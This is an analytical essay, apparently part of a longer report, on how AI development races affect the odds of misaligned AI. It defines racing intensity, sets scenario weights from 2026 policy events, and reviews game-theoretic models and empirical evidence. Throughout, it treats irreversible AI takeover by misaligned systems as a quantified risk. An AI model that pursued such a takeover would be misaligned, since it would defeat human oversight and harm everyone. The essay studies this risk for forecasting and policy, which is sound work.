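One definition calls competition intense when the parties follow a "win at all costs" strategy for more than a year. This measures intent, which precedes decisions about speed and safety, and the one-year minimum excludes brief panics. But "all costs" includes safety, so the definition is partly circular. It is also so strict that a company could race hard and still not meet it because it delayed a single training run.

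The share of its computing power that a company uses to make its AI more capable is easier to check. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Auditors with access to the companies would check the split. But a lower share doesn't always mean less capability research. A company that cuts its share from 50 to 5 percent while its computing power grows tenfold does as much as before. Safety and capability work are also hard to separate. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and assumes that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of computing power on them directly.

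*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses speed as the variable in a mathematical model of two competing firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing flat out). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, advances at its own steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and the annual risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. Speed is therefore separate from danger, and a firm that races while still below the threshold runs no risk. Using speed avoids the circularity of "unsafe development" when estimating misalignment, but brings it back when estimating capability, because developers' speed largely determines whether capable AI arrives by the horizon. Firms in the model also consider the danger when choosing their speed,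 and nobody knows what real-world pace corresponds to a speed of 1.

The number of rivals is easy to count but can mislead as a measure of racing intensity. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains that the project's Plan A, a proposal for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, would let more companies in more countries catch up with the leaders. There would be little racing in that future despite the many rivals, while two companies a few weeks apart could race very hard.

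The leader's margin is the number of months it could pause development before someone overtook it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts futures by a similar quantity, the time available for safety work. That time is about ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own lead. Margins are hard to observe because companies use models internally before releasing them. They also measure only what a leader could do, since a company with a two-year lead may use none of it for safety work.

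These definitions disagree most sharply about a single dominant developer that moves at full speed while its nearest rival is years behind.

| Definition | What it measures | A lone developer at full speed counts as |
|---|---|---|
| "Win at all costs" for over a year | Intent | Unclear, since there is nobody to beat |
| Share of computing power for capability research | Allocation of resources | A race, if the share is high |
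| Speed from 0 to 1 | Pace | A race |
| Number of rivals | Market structure | No race |
| Leader's margin | Room to slow down | No race |

A developer can be fast and dangerous without any competition. In a separate model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that even a monopolist keeps advancing its technology until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk of disaster. An agreement with rivals would not slow such a developer, because its speed doesn't depend on them.

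Racing intensity should therefore mean competitive pressure, or how much ground a leading developer expects to lose if it alone slows down. The pressure rises when rivals are close and falls when enforceable limits hold them back too. Speed and spending are effects of this pressure, so they are useful signs of it but should not define it. The definition depends on what developers expect because a company that wrongly believes a rival is catching up has the same reason to hurry as one that is right. By this definition, the lone developer is not racing. That scenario combines low pressure with a high capability factor, which weakens the link between racing and capability and so reduces the dependence shift.

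### How many levels, and where to put them

Racing pressure comes in degrees, so dividing it into a few scenarios can distort the estimate. Suppose pressure is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and that across this range the capability factor rises linearly from 40 to 80 percent and the misalignment factor from 10 to 40 percent. The endpoints match the coordinated pace and the intense race in the earlier example, but most futures now fall between them.

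For straight lines, the covariance of the two factors is the product of their slopes and the variance of the pressure, which is its average squared distance from the mean:

dependence shift = 0.4 × 0.3 × Var(pressure).

If racing intensity is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its variance is one-twelfth, or 0.083, so the true shift is 1 percentage point. Two equally likely scenarios at the extremes have a variance of 0.25, which is three times too large and gives a shift of 3 points. Placing the two scenarios at the average of each half, 0.25 and 0.75, gives a variance of 0.0625, which is a quarter too small because it leaves out the residual dependence within each half.

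| Scenarios | Variance of pressure | Dependence shift | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 (exact) | 0.083 | 1.0 point | 16.0% |
| Two, at 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 3.0 points | 18.0% |
| Two, at the average of each half | 0.0625 | 0.75 points | 15.75% |
| Three, at the average of each third | 0.074 | 0.9 points | 15.9% |
| Three, at 0, 0.5 and 1, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 | 0.083 | 1.0 point | 16.0% |

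All five rows have the same independent baseline of 15 percent. When scenarios are set at the averages of equal bands, the shortfall is one divided by the square of the number of bands, or a quarter for two bands, a ninth for three and a twenty-fifth for five. Three bands are usually enough. Going from three to five would add less than a tenth of a point here and require estimating six more numbers.

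The larger danger is choosing extreme scenarios, such as an all-out race and a worldwide treaty, because they are vivid. An estimator who splits the probability between those two will exaggerate the dependence, unless intermediate scenarios really are unlikely, perhaps because a partial agreement would soon collapse. The last row keeps both extremes but gives them small weights and puts most of the probability in the middle.

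Published sets of scenarios are not quite suitable as they stand. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, describes four plans. Plan A is an international agreement to slow down. In Plan B, the US government builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on alignment, while sabotaging projects that won't cooperate. Plans C and D are both races between companies, and differ mainly in whether the leader worries about alignment, which builds misalignment into the definition again. The plans aren't ordered by racing intensity either, since the rivalry between countries may be fiercer in Plan B than in Plan C. Their definitions also vary between writers. Kokotajlo's Plan C has the government regulating AI companies, but too lightly to delay them by more than a few months, whereas Marsh's has little government involvement. And a future in which AI progress stalls follows none of these plans,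 so their probabilities can't be used directly as weights for levels of racing.

Three levels based on pressure avoid most of these problems:

- **Intense race:** there is no enforced limit on the pace of development, and at least one rival could overtake a leader that slowed down alone.
- **Coordinated pace:** enforced limits cover every developer near the frontier, in all countries.
- **Restrained race:** everything else, such as a US law that binds American companies but not Chinese ones.

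The middle level covers every case the other levels leave out, including a lone developer working at full speed. An estimator who thinks that case at all likely needs a separate scenario for it, because its capability factor is very different from those of the other middle-level cases.

### Evidence for race weights in late 2026

For the coordinated level, 80,000 Hours reports that Plan A gives its own scenario, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Marsh ranks Plan A as the least likely of the four plans and Plans C and D as the most likely. The 5 to 20 percent forecast has no deadline, and in the scenario a US president faces the choice in 2028 or 2029, so the probability by the end of 2028 should be somewhat lower than the middle of that range. Ten percent is a reasonable starting estimate.

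The interview dates from the last days of July 2026, before most of the events that follow. How far each event should move the 10 percent estimate depends on how much more likely it was if the world was heading for coordination than if it was not. An event 1.5 times as likely under coordination raises the estimate to 14 percent, and one twice as likely raises it to 18 percent.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter is weak evidence for coordination. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories ask for preparation to slow down later, with no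 change of pace now. One would also expect employees to be frightened in an intense race. The letter therefore justifies raising the probability of coordination from 10 percent to at most about 14 percent.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and attempted coordination with authoritarian governments. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels. The heads of rival companies, including Altman, expressed support. Such statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. In January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said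 they would favor slowing if all their competitors did too, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

In the November follow-up, Amodei proposed a law under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

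Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait is far too short, even if self-improving AI needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six such waits add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to what Amodei hoped for in September. Both totals are upper limits, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

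Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify the change in Anthropic's training date, because they never saw the original date and won't see the new one. It adds that the company's products kept appearing on schedule. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic's voluntary steps barely change the pressure on anyone, so they should move the race weights by a point at most.

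A binding wait, by contrast, would by definition turn an intense race into a restrained one. The AI Futures Project argues that slower US companies would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal, so the wait might shrink the American lead less than one would expect. But the law would need enforcement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that a reluctant company would find it hard to game the required risk reports, and says that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised. Other critics, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies. Amodei's proposal and the industry support for pacing might justify moving five to ten percentage points of probability from the intense race to the restrained one.

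The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology executives signed on September 29, offers little reason to change the race weights. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes these four layers and notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no new law. None of its terms limits the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message to companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the audits work, they could justify lowering the misalignment factor within each scenario, but not changing the race weights. The lack of a speed limit is slight evidence for an intense race, because Amodei signed the accord less than three weeks after calling for a slowdown.

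Signs of cooperation between the United States and China are mixed. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline doesn't limit what either side builds. President Trump had rejected the proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development, according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation. Technology seems to be the smaller obstacle, since Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare and inspect. Together, the hotline and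 the hostile statements probably cancel most of the increase from the letter, returning the probability of a coordinated pace to around 10 percent.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. The bill would limit American developers far more than Amodei's proposal would. But it would need the signature of a president who has rejected even a slowdown, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, so it adds perhaps one percentage point to the probability of a restrained race. Amodei also backs three bills aimed at restraining China, including the Chip Security Act. Their effect on racing pressure is ambiguous, because a bigger American lead would give US companies more room to slow down, but Marsh warns that it could also make the United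 States less interested in a deal.

The government's recent actions may be better evidence than any bill. Earlier in 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another, according to Fortune. These measures restricted the release of finished models but left companies free to develop new ones. Still, they show that the government can act against a leading company within weeks and without a new law, which justifies raising the probability of the restrained race by a few percentage points.

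The employees' letter, Amodei's essays and the support from other executives have common causes, chiefly the faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face break-in, so an estimator should not multiply all this evidence together as if each piece were independent. Four independent pieces of evidence, each 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for coordination as in one that is not, would raise a 10 percent probability of coordination to 36 percent. If all four reflect the same news, they count as one piece and raise it only to 14 percent.

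These considerations suggest weights of roughly 70 percent for an intense race, 20 percent for a restrained race and 10 percent for a coordinated pace. Only the 10 percent figure starts from a published forecast, which is itself one group's opinion. The rest is judgment, and reasonable people could differ by 15 or 20 points on the intense race. The next table shows how much that disagreement matters. It sets pressure at 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three levels and assumes, as before, that both factors rise linearly with pressure.

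| Weights (intense, restrained, coordinated) | Independent baseline | Scenario mixture | Dependence shift | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 19.5% | 21.3% | 1.8 points | 1.09 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 24.5% | 25.8% | 1.3 points | 1.05 |
| 85%, 10%, 5% | 28.1% | 28.9% | 0.8 points | 1.03 |

As in the earlier two-scenario example, the weights mainly affect the level of risk. The headline estimate rises by 7.6 points from the top row to the bottom, while the correction for dependence stays below 2 points in every row.

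## How much does racing change the speed of development and the risk of misalignment?

The scenario mixtures so far have used invented factors, and the dependence shift varies with how much each factor differs between a race and a coordinated pace. Economists and game theorists have built several models that are relevant to these differences, but there are far fewer measurements.

### Trading safety for the lead

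*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 gives up 0.7 points of score and, if it wins, runs a 30 percent risk of disaster.

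Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. With enmity of 0 a team does not care who wins, and with enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e, where s is the safety level that all the teams have chosen. But with n teams, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when

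s = µ ÷ (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With five teams, enmity of 1 and µ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If all capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough of a margin to discourage the runner-up, so it takes more risk the closer the two are. The next table applies the formulas for all three cases with µ set to 2, which means the largest possible gap in capability counts twice as much as abandoning safety altogether.

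| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the risk in this model, and a larger µ never raises it, because skimping on safety gives a team less of an advantage when capability matters more. Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

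The harm from public information depends on a strong assumption, that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, lets luck affect who wins. It finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The paper also relaxes the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The more the losers' systems matter, the higher the risk, partly because losers tend to be the teams that cut the most corners and partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

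The model of Armstrong and colleagues has a more basic limitation for a scenario mixture, because it doesn't represent time. Some team always builds the AI, and cutting safety changes which team wins but not how soon. Enmity can therefore raise the misalignment factor, from 45 to 67 percent in the last column for five teams, but it can't change the capability factor, so the model can inform only the misalignment half of the estimate. Taking both factors from it would give a dependence shift of zero, whatever the weights on high and low enmity.

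### Does another rival make development less safe?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps in the contest that follows, but a catastrophe strikes everyone if any player passes an unknown danger threshold. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses, so a player with tighter ones gives up power without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how loose those can be.

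A single developer would be more cautious than competing developers are. Recklessness is greatest with two competitors and falls as more join, because loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to change who wins when there are many contestants. In Polborn's equilibrium condition, this holds as long as the competitor that most values winning values it less than avoiding a catastrophe. If it values winning more, adding a third competitor increases recklessness.

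A later model co-authored by Polborn suggests the opposite. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and the risk of doom once it arrives is higher, which is the pattern a positive dependence shift requires.

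The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms below which each expects to benefit from AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out will still suffer any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it may as well try to win.

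Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, but they increase the danger in a crowded market. One plausible reason is that firms with something to gain from AGI have a motive to protect that gain. If only a few firms were competing, a cap on computing power could therefore slow development and also make it riskier, so an estimator should not assume that every measure that slows AI also lowers the misalignment factor.

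These models give different results for the effect of adding rivals because they treat newcomers differently. In Polborn's 2025 model, restraint has no direct penalty, and a newcomer lowers everyone's chance of winning. In the 2026 model, a newcomer splits a fixed pool of resources further and shifts more of it toward speed. Real newcomers probably do some of each, and they may also bring their own resources. This is another reason to define race scenarios by competitive pressure instead of the number of companies.

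### The AI Futures Project's example

In a worked example from August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimates both the length and the danger of the takeoff period, the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With a "safety-case" regime in place, the chance falls to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

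Under such a regime, outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate how much risk each company's work creates, and the government caps that risk. With three leading companies, the example implies an average of roughly 1 percent a month. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and gives the figures "for the sake of example".

Delay may not account for most of the improvement from 75 to 40 percent. If three companies each create a risk of 1 percent a month, their combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months, no longer than the full-speed takeoff. The monthly figure is rough, so the regime could still add some time. But the proposal also describes ways to make each month safer, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaved or using less efficient designs whose reasoning people can follow.

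The example also describes a law that binds American companies while China may continue at full speed. Under the definitions used here for race weights, that is a restrained race, so the 40 percent figure belongs in the middle scenario. Using it for a coordinated pace would probably overstate the risk under coordination.

### Gan's model of the takeoff period

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan builds a model around these figures and works out how fast competing labs would choose to go. Capability, written F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. At each moment there is a hazard, which is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already:

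hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use, which accumulates month by month. The second term is the danger of training more capable AI whose properties nobody yet knows, which accumulates as capabilities advance. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. At the usual level of effort, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives 75 percent.

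Slowing down lets labs reach each capability level with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them to the danger at that level for more months. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would raise the risk. With Gan's chosen numbers, the added knowledge has the larger effect, so delay lowers the total risk.

Labs slow down by moving computing power from capability research to serving customers, while safety research stays at 5 percent. Modest cuts to capability research don't delay progress much, because total computing power doubles every six months and a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each capability level. Halving capability research's share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22 months.

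The labs compete for a commercial prize. If lab n finishes after Tₙ months, its chance of winning is

e^(−κTₙ) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs),

where κ measures how much an early finish helps. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three labs, one that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize instead of one in three.

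A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all of them, but a lab deciding whether to speed up considers only its own loss. With three equal labs, each counts only a third of the industry's loss, while keeping the whole benefit of finishing earlier. It also ignores losses to everyone outside the industry.

These quantities determine how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. Finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25 percent to a lab because profits arrive earlier, and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize improve. The lab counts only a third of the hazard, so a month of delay must lower the industry's total hazard H by three times 2.75 percent, or about 0.083. A common rule that slows all labs equally leaves their odds of winning unchanged and counts the whole industry's loss, so a month of delay is worthwhile under it if H falls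 by at least 0.0025.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
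| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row maximizes the labs' joint profits. A rule chosen to be best for society would also have to weigh delayed benefits and the lives at stake.

The fall from 75 to 53 percent with two labs comes entirely from slower racing. Gan adjusts the hazard so that, at any given pace, the industry is equally dangerous however many labs it has. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, an extra lab can lead the others to race less hard, but the total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five.

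Gan's results also indicate how much of the risk from racing comes from competition for the prize and how much comes from labs ignoring part of the harm. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the risk drops to 12 percent, even though each lab still ignores two-thirds of the harm. If each lab instead counts all the hazard it adds but still competes for the prize, the risk is 33 percent. Because the two causes multiply each other, the share attributed to competition depends on which cause one removes first. Removing competition closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39 percent if it is removed second.

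In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, both causes of racing would disappear, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would advance the whole industry. The labs would then slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and publishing also helps foreign competitors, which the model omits.

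### One careful lab, or better safety research

One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that slows all three. If one lab cuts capability research to the coordinated level of 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. With a milder cut to 10 percent, the risk is 68 percent if only one lab makes the cut and 52 percent if all three do.

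Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such examples, since their model implies that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step toward caution by slowing down if the prize is large compared with whatever else each lab would lose in a catastrophe, and by speeding up if it is small. The model's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so a small step there has no effect on rivals. A voluntary pledge by one company is therefore weak grounds for lowering a whole scenario's misalignment factor.

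Labs also respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research produced knowledge 25 percent faster and labs kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But each month of delay is then worth less to the labs, so they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, this response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Even if every lab spends 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk is still 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety share under a common rule.

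This offset depends on the assumption that labs take more care when development is more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, enough danger rules out perpetual racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes much less caution. In its model, the harm from a shared catastrophe does not affect each competitor's decision, because the competitor would suffer it whoever caused it, and only the fear of coming second remains. In such a race, making the technology safer or more dangerous would not change how fast anyone goes.

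### What Gan assumes and what follows

Gan's 75 percent figure and 18-month takeoff period are not independent of the AI Futures Project's identical figures. An estimator who treated the match as confirmation, or averaged the two sources, would count one opinion twice.

| Status | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Taken from the AI Futures Project's example | 18 months and 75 percent at full speed; about 40 percent under a safety-case regime; three companies |
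| Assumed by Gan | Racing labs use 50 percent of computing power for capability research; computing power doubles every six months; the prize is half of the industry's value; half of the hazard comes from having AI in use and half from progress |
| Adjusted to fit the first two rows | How fast safety research reduces the hazard; how much an early finish helps a lab win |
| Derived from the model | 69 months and 6 percent under a common rule; the risks with two, four or five labs; the effect of one lab's restraint; the safety gains lost to faster racing |

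The row for three racing labs in the results table is an input, because Gan chose κ so that three competing labs would settle on 50 percent research. The model would give 18 months and 75 percent for that share regardless of why labs chose it. The other rows provide the new information, especially the 6 percent figure.

That figure depends heavily on Gan's assumption that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which sets how quickly safety research reduces danger in the model. The AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent for a regime of risk caps, not a pause, and Gan acknowledges that applying it to a pause is a modeling assumption. If part of the improvement came from safer practices, the model overstates the benefit of extra time.

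Gan then extends this rate of learning, which was set using 12 months, to 69 months, by which point safety knowledge has cut the hazard at any given capability level by more than 99 percent. Safety research might keep reducing the hazard at that rate for nearly six years, but nobody has shown that it would. The AI Futures Project gives a reason for doubt when it discusses rules that, like Gan's, hold research to a constant share of computing power. Most of the extra time under such a rule comes while AI is still relatively weak, but the group thinks time is most valuable later, when smarter AI can help with alignment. Gan's model counts a month of safety research equally at every stage. On the other hand, a rule that allowed fast progress early and slowed it late might do better than a constant share, so coordination might bring the 6 percent figure lower.

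Gan also reports results for a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so racing adds 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the ratio between the two risks falls from about 13 to about 7. The method fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because no value of κ then makes labs settle on 50 percent research. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, according to Gan. These are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which should carry a higher risk, but someone who shares the researchers' optimism may still be unable to use this calibration.

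Even if the calibration is right, the model supplies only part of the capability factor. It begins when AI automates coding and does not cover how racing affects the years before that. AI Futures Project members' median dates for this milestone are between 2027 and 2030. If it came in January 2029, three racing labs would finish the takeoff period in mid-2030, and labs under the common rule in late 2034. With a horizon at the end of 2032, the pace of the race could largely determine whether the most capable AI arrives by then. A horizon of 2050 would include both dates.

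### What researchers have measured

A good study would compare how long companies test their models, or how much they spend on safety, when competition is stronger and when it is weaker, with other conditions similar. No published study seems to do this for leading AI companies. Gan describes the model's targets as illustrative, not causal estimates. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that competition does not always reduce safety, so its effects need to be established in the setting being studied.

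The most direct reports concern testing time at OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups had just days to assess the company's latest models, and that the tests had become less thorough (summarized in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with the earlier model GPT-4, and that sources attributed the change to a wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The drop is large, but this is one company at two points in time, and much besides competition changed in between. Better tools can also shorten testing without weakening it, although the sources' complaint about thoroughness suggests that this was not the whole explanation.

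In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge it had made in the first version of its safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the pledge committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The episode is good evidence that rivals' behavior influences what a company promises, although a company that wants to loosen its rules has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors. It does not show how much riskier Anthropic's models became as a result.

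According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Competition can also increase safety spending. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that it should encourage companies to spend considerably on preventing many ordinary accidents, because customers pay partly for reliability. The worry is that companies will neglect research on rare catastrophes, which does little for this year's product. Safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so a company's total safety budget could grow under competition while it neglected the research that matters most for misalignment. The paper's evidence of neglect consists largely of press stories about rushed evaluations.

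Experiments allow more control but are further from the real decision. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed the choices of 338 people who played the safe-or-unsafe racing game in pairs, with the maximum risk from carelessness set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. They had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

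The findings about racing came from analyses the researchers added afterwards. In their fullest statistical models, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was fragile. It was barely statistically significant when the analysis included each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113).

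These results bear on how pressure spreads between rivals, but the experiment could not measure the effect of competition itself, because every pair raced under the same rules and no group played without a rival. Careless players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI company would endanger everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the direct evidence on races and safety as limited. They also cite economic research in which competition stimulates innovation under some conditions and weakens the incentive to innovate under others, so even the effect of racing on speed is uncertain.

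The best-measured example comes from biology. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out protein structures and deposit them in a public database, which gives each structure objective quality scores. A scientist who keeps working on a structure improves it but risks losing credit to a rival who publishes first. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and scientists completed them faster but less well.

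Promising structures might simply be harder to determine well, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. Difficulty alone should have produced the same pattern in these scientists' work, but the pattern was weaker, which supports the view that competition itself led to rushing. The effect is not trivial, since the estimated cost of improving the poor structures is between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

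Of this evidence, the protein study comes closest to what a scenario mixture needs, because it measured speed and quality together and found that both moved in the expected directions. But its results can't be used to set a number for AI, because the consequences of poor work are so different. A poor protein structure harms other scientists' work, but someone can redo it later. A catastrophe caused by a dangerous AI would be irreversible and would also harm the people who built it. AI developers might be more careful than the biologists because they fear that outcome, or less careful because the commercial prize is so large.

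### Choosing the gap in risk

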